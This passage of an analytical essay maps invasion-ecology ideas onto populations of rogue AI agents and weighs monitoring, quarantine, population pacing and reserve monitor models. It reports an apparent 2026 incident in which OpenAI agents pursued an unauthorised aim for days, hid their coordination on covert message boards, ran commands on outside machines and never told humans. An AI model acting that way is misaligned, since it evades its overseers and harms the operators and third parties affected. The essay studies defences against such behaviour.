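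For now, repeated arrivals are the better explanation, because they require only what we already know, that OpenAI ran many agents with web access and that some of its models readily used improvised channels. The attribution to OpenAI is also less certain here than for the Hugging Face attack, since it rests on outside researchers' analysis of public traces.

### A judgement by stage

| Stage | Reported | Inferred | Judgement |
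|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Agents pursued an aim their operator had not authorised, for days, without anyone stopping them | The July group arose from learned habits, not from old messages | Yes, probably more than once |
| Established | OpenAI supplied the new agents, and activity fell when runs ended | No members kept running after OpenAI's shutdown | No |
| Spreading | The agents' commands ran on 41 of Hugging Face's machines | No agent ran on those machines | No |

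Like the hijacked household devices that Bailey described, the 41 machines only carried out instructions from agents running elsewhere. For the period METR studied, the judgement that the group did not spread is the firmest of the three. We know less about the days after 13 July, which METR did not investigate. The main source for those days is OpenAI's account of its own systems.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. This is compatible with the table because it concerns what later groups might do and how much warning they would give.

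An epidemiologist could make a stronger objection to the second row. Measles persists in a large city because parents keep having children who can catch it, and doctors regard it as established there even though it does not create its own hosts. By this standard, the habit of using hidden message boards was established at OpenAI from May to July. It outlasted the agents that started it and returned after OpenAI erased the messages. It also appeared in agents running on a different model, and OpenAI kept providing new agents that could pick it up.

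This objection is right about the habit, and it shows that counting only the agents would understate the problem, but it is less convincing about the group. A city can't stop having children to get rid of measles, but OpenAI could stop launching agents, and the group collapsed when it did. However, OpenAI had been able to do so since May and took more than two months to realise that it should, so its control over the supply did nothing to limit the group during that time. The judgement that the group never became established therefore depends on the operator noticing in time, and it would no longer hold if investigators found even a small number of agents that kept adding members without new agents from their operator.

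## Choosing a response while the population is small

People can respond to an introduced population in five ways, and the cheapest ones are available only early in an invasion.

| Response | When it is possible | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Before the first arrival | Checks on many arrivals, most of them harmless |
| Detect early | From the first arrival | Searches that usually find nothing |
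| Eradicate | While people can reach every individual | A large effort for a limited time |
| Contain | While the population has an edge that people can patrol | A smaller effort that never ends |
| Live with it | Always | Continuing damage, and protection for whatever matters most |

Veitch and Clout (2002), in *Turning the Tide*, rank prevention first and eradication second. They favor eradication over control because eradication ends the costs, while control goes on forever. In Italy, animal-rights campaigners stopped the eradication of a newly arrived population of grey squirrels. Veitch and Clout expect later control to kill many more squirrels than eradication would have.

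Eradication requires a method that puts every individual at risk, a commitment to finish, and a way to stop the species coming back. People must also remove individuals faster than the population replaces them. Panetta and Timmins, in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, add that this has to hold at every density. Suppose a population grows by 20 per cent a year, and hunters kill half of it each year when animals are common but only a tenth when they are scarce. Numbers drop quickly at first, but once the animals are scarce the population grows again, by about 8 per cent a year. Eradication would be easier if there were a critical size below which the population died out on its own, because hunters would only have to push it below that size.

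### Waiting during a lag phase

A new population often stays small and local for years before it spreads, and ecologists call this period the lag phase. In 1995 the ecologist Ingo Kowarik reported that trees and shrubs in Germany's Brandenburg region had begun to spread an average of 147 years after people introduced them. His average covers only species that did spread, so it doesn't help predict whether a tree species that has stayed local for 50 years will ever spread.

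A lag may occur because repeated arrivals keep a population just below its critical size until a good year lifts it above that size. A species may also need to adapt, or its surroundings may have to change. But sometimes there is no real lag, because steady growth from a small number looks flat. Ten plants that increase by 30 per cent a year take almost 18 years to reach 1,000. A botanist who notices only populations of that size will think the plant suddenly began to spread. Yearly counts can distinguish the two cases, because a population that only looks flat already has a growth factor well above one.

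*Seventies Rule for the Establishment of Non-Native Marine Species* (Coppis and Gittenberger, 2024) describes a dilemma about whether to act early. People have sometimes eradicated marine species locally during the lag phase, including a mussel and a kelp. Eradication becomes virtually impossible once a species spreads through natural habitats. But if the species was going to die out anyway, doing nothing would have been cheaper.

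A comparison of 27 published lists of marine species, excluding fish and microscopic species, found that in the north-east Atlantic and the Mediterranean, an average of 76 per cent of the species first detected in a region between 1991 and 2020 had become established. This probably overstates the rate for all introductions, because it misses failures that nobody noticed, but someone deciding what to do about a species that divers have just found needs the rate for detected species.

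How much the rate matters depends on the stakes. Let C be the cost of an eradication attempt, e the chance that it succeeds, D the damage if the species establishes, and p the chance that it establishes if left alone. An attempt prevents damage of p × e × D on average, so it is worth making when

p > C/(eD).

If an attempt costs $1 million and has an 80 per cent chance of success, and the damage would be $50 million, the threshold for p is 2.5 per cent. The attempt is worthwhile whether p is 10 per cent, as in the tens rule, or 76 per cent. If the damage would be $5 million, the threshold rises to 25 per cent and the attempt is worthwhile only at the higher base rate.

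Another option is to wait a year and act only if the population survives. In Washington State, 123 of 192 possible spongy moth colonies (64 per cent) died out within a year without treatment, so waiting would have avoided the cost of treating them. If treatment were certain to work in either year, waiting would cost less on average unless treating a colony became more than 2.8 times as expensive.

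But treatment usually becomes less reliable as a population grows. Suppose that treating a colony costs $1 million now and $2 million next year, that the chance of success falls from 95 to 75 per cent, and that the 30 colonies that did not die out by themselves would each have caused $50 million of damage. Treating every colony at once would cost about $1.4 million per colony, including damage after failed treatments, and waiting would cost about $2.7 million. Most of the difference comes from the lower chance of success. Waiting also makes sense only if somebody keeps counting and has decided in advance which count will trigger action.

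With AI agents, the case for waiting is usually weaker. If stopping a suspicious run costs $10,000 and has a 90 per cent chance of preventing $10 million of damage, it is worthwhile when the chance of that damage exceeds about 0.1 per cent. If 99 of every 100 alerts are false alarms, the chance that a real deviant group would do the damage has to exceed 11 per cent. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff effectively chose to wait when they let a test continue after an alert about a message board. The main board of the Hugging Face attack appeared 11 days later.

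Early detection is therefore worth the effort. Anthropic found its January break-in about seven months later, too late to choose between acting and waiting.

### Why small infestations are easier to remove

The best-known figures on area come from Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn's 2002 study of 53 infestations of 18 weed species that California's agriculture department had tried to eradicate. Professional teams could usually eradicate infestations smaller than one hectare. They succeeded with about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000 hectares. Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought eradicating larger infestations was very unlikely with realistic resources.

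Part of the reason is that a few missed plants can undo the work. If searchers have a 99 per cent chance of finding each plant, their chance of finding every plant is 90 per cent when there are 10, 37 per cent when there are 100 and almost zero when there are 1,000. A second, independent search would raise the chance for 1,000 plants to 90 per cent, but it would double the work. Seeds make the task longer still. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* lists the area infested and how long the seeds survive as two of the most commonly cited predictors of success, after the ability to stop the weed coming back in.

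Insects show a similar pattern. In 2014 Patrick Tobin and his colleagues analysed 672 eradication programmes against 130 species of insects and their relatives in 91 countries. The size of the infested area, how easily people could detect the species, the detection method and what the species fed on all helped to predict success. Control tools made for a particular group of species, such as scents that attract only those insects, also seemed to help. A programme's cost did not predict its outcome, but spending more may still help, because larger infestations both cost more and are harder to eradicate.

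Better methods can make it possible to clear larger areas. Veitch and Clout report that teams in New Zealand were removing rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times larger than the first islands cleared about 40 years before. A fast response can also work against a species that breeds quickly. In 1999 the black-striped mussel was found in a 12.5-hectare bay in Darwin, Australia, probably within six months of its arrival. Authorities quarantined the bay and treated it with bleach and copper sulphate, and the mussel did not reappear.

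Records like these probably overstate what eradication achieves, because hardly any include similar populations that people left alone. Some small infestations would have died out anyway, as most of the Washington colonies did, but they count as successes if a team treated them first. Failures can also be hard to recognise. Programmes against the Mediterranean fruit fly have run in California since 1975, and experts disagree about whether the flies that keep turning up are new arrivals or survivors that traps missed.

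For a group of agents, the nearest equivalent of area is the number of separately administered systems that the agents or their files have reached. OpenAI controlled the systems its agents were on, yet the shutdown took nine days. A clean-up also has to find the files that agents left behind, just as weeders have to deal with seeds.

### Releasing an enemy on purpose

When people can't reach every individual, they can try to raise the loss rate. Australia did this to the rabbits descended from Thomas Austin's import by releasing the myxoma virus. The virus comes from South American rabbits, which it barely harms, so it was a new enemy for the European rabbit, not one it had escaped by being moved to Australia. Scientists released it in the Murray Valley in 1950. At first it seemed to have died out, but that summer mosquitoes spread it along the rivers. By a common estimate, Australia's rabbit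 population fell from 600 million to 100 million in two years.

In the first epidemics the virus killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years the most common strains killed between 70 and 95 per cent. Mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on living rabbits, so a strain that kills quickly has little time to spread. If a rabbit can pass on the virus from the sixth day of infection until it dies, one that dies on day 12 is infectious for six days. One that dies on day 23 is infectious for 17 days and can infect nearly three times as many others.

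The rabbits changed as well. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues tested wild rabbits from one area against the same strain of virus year after year. That strain killed about 90 per cent of them at first and about 25 per cent after seven epidemics. By the early 1990s the number of rabbits had recovered to an estimated 200 to 300 million. The virus succeeded as a control, keeping numbers well below the old peak, but it did not come close to eradicating the rabbits.

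A one-off kill gains little time, because a population that doubles every year recovers from 100 million to 600 million in under three years. The virus had a longer effect because it kept killing. The share of infected rabbits that died gave earlier warning than the total number of rabbits, because it fell while the population was still low. An operator who relies on a monitor to remove deviant agents can measure the equivalent by planting known cases and counting how many it catches. Unlike a virus, a monitor weakens only if the agents adapt to it or the operator neglects or relaxes it, and the operator can replace it.

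### Quarantining infected devices

Agents on other people's household devices would be much harder to remove than agents in a data centre. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, Zhou and Freeman, the Anthropic researchers who warned about this, cited one encouraging precedent. When an internet provider quarantined customers whose devices were infected with Mirai malware, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent among customers who received no notice.

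The figures come from *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), a randomised trial at a European provider with several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers assigned infected customers to three groups. The provider blocked the first group from all but 41 websites and showed them a page explaining the infection and how to deal with it. It emailed the second group the same information and took no action on the third for 14 days.

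| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Emailed | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantined | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

In the group left alone, 74 per cent of customers got rid of the infection, so quarantine added 18 percentage points to reach 92 per cent. It also reduced the share still infected from 26 to 8 per cent, but those shares represent about 11 and three customers, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger. Email made no measurable difference.

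The high cleanup rate among customers left alone is probably due in part to restarts, which remove Mirai from a device. Over a third of the infections in that group disappeared within an hour. In a separate network for businesses, where people may switch devices off less often, only 58 per cent of infections cleared up without any notice to the customer. But restarting doesn't fix the weakness that let Mirai in. When Çetin and colleagues restarted seven vulnerable devices in the laboratory to clean them, six caught Mirai again, within an hour on average. Yet only five of 97 customers quarantined in an earlier round were infected again in the following five months, and the researchers could not explain why.

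Many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third of those in quarantine reported running antivirus software on their computers, which does nothing for an infected camera or video recorder. Around 40 per cent disconnected a device, which does work. Owners can therefore end an infection without understanding it, which is encouraging for dealing with other kinds of software on household devices.

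The result may not carry over to AI agents. If they survived a restart, far fewer infections would end unaided, and customers would have to do more than switch a device off and on. Even with losses like those in the trial, quarantine might not be enough. Five days after the start, about 40 per cent of infections remained among customers left alone, against 12 per cent among those in quarantine. If each agent ran on one device and needed five days to start adding others, each one that lasted that long would have to add an average of 2.5 others without quarantine, or about eight with it, to keep the population steady. A slow replicator would probably not add eight, but a fast one might.

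Detection was a more serious limit, because the provider acted on daily reports that covered only about 10 per cent of the infected addresses that a more sensitive system detected. If the provider quarantined one infected customer in ten and the rest recovered at the same rate as the group left alone, the share clean after 14 days would rise only from 74 to about 76 per cent. This estimate is pessimistic, because the reports may cover many more customers over several months than on a single day.

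Noroozian emphasises in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that quarantine also has drawbacks. In the earlier round, 18 of the 97 customers said they could not work, 13 complained and five threatened to leave. About half called the help desk. The provider has to deal with these problems while the benefits go mostly to other people, so Çetin and colleagues doubt that providers will adopt quarantine widely without stronger incentives. The clearest sign of failure would be a steady or rising number of infected addresses in data that the provider does not use to choose whom to quarantine. Zhou and Freeman recommend making devices harder to break into, but also preparing for self-replicating AI to be permanent, the last response in the first table.

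### Raising agent numbers gradually

Crawley and Tanaka propose acting before such a population exists. A developer would increase the number of agents gradually and keep it below the estimated critical size for each model, which they call population pacing. It would first find that size through ecological red teaming. Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways a system can do harm, and these tests would measure how success at hacking or escape changes with the number of agents, how many new members the captured computing power could support, and how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised agents. They note that existing tests on groups of agents keep the group size fixed.

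The tests would take many agent runs and a lot of time. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 463 agents succeed 20 per cent of the time, which is just enough to hold their number steady. Measuring that rate to within two percentage points would take about 1,500 attempts, or roughly 700,000 agent runs. Even then, the critical size could be anywhere from about 225 to 940. Going from 16 agents to the 10,000 that OpenAI has run at once would take about ten doublings, and each new model would need its own tests. If each doubling took a week, a developer would have to wait more than two months to use a new model at full scale.

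Large tests could also cause the problem they are meant to detect, since the Hugging Face attack began in a test of hacking ability. A controlled environment may not prevent this. OpenAI thought it had kept its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them shared a message board. A developer that set its limit by the size of each assigned team would have counted a population of one, so the limit has to apply to all the agents that could reach each other if a barrier failed.

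Pacing also depends on a critical size existing. Without one, limiting the number of agents reduces only how many deviant groups are likely to arise. One developer's limit also wouldn't restrain agents that others run on open-weight models. Still, gradual increases are useful even if the theory is wrong, because they limit the damage from an unexpected result.

The developer could write down a prediction before each increase and compare it with the result, to find out early whether pacing is failing. In the example, results from 16 agents predict that 100 agents will succeed 15.6 per cent of the time. If they succeeded 30 per cent of the time, the estimate of the critical size would be far too high, and the developer should stop adding agents. The clearest sign of failure would be growth in a group that the estimate had classed as too small to grow.

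### Holding a stronger model back

Chassang takes a different proposal from medicine. The World Health Organization classes some antibiotics as reserve drugs, which doctors use only when others are inadequate, so that bacteria have few chances to become resistant. Chassang suggests that developers likewise keep a gap between the models they deploy widely and a stronger model they use for monitoring and intervention. Deviant agents would then have no chance to adapt in advance to the model that monitors them. He argues by analogy and has not tested the proposal.

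If the reserve model has to be six months ahead, customers get every new model six months late, and the developer loses sales to competitors that don't wait. The gap would also close if another company released an equally capable model. The delay might still be worthwhile for a developer that has no other way to check its agents' work. METR's investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, to read most of the transcripts.

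But a stronger model may not be more trustworthy. About 95 per cent of the agents in that attack ran on an internal research model, so keeping a model in-house does not make it safe. A developer would have to test the reserve model's behaviour before relying on it, and let it do little more than read and report. The proposal would be failing if the reserve model caught a shrinking share of planted cases, or no more of them than the deployed models do.

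Chassang also suggests training ordinary agents to report deviant ones. He compares the ordinary agents to civilians in an insurgency, who often know more than the authorities do. Their reports could expose a group while it is still small, because the agents it tries to recruit are the first to hear from it. In July 2026, however, none of the agents on the message board told a human about the attack.

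Training agents to report would also produce false alarms. If each of 10,000 agents had a one in 1,000 chance of filing a mistaken report each day, staff would have about ten to check daily. That seems manageable, but if staff began to ignore reports, the system would be little better than none. An operator could test both the agents and the staff by planting an agent that tries to recruit others, then recording how many agents report it and how long staff take to respond.
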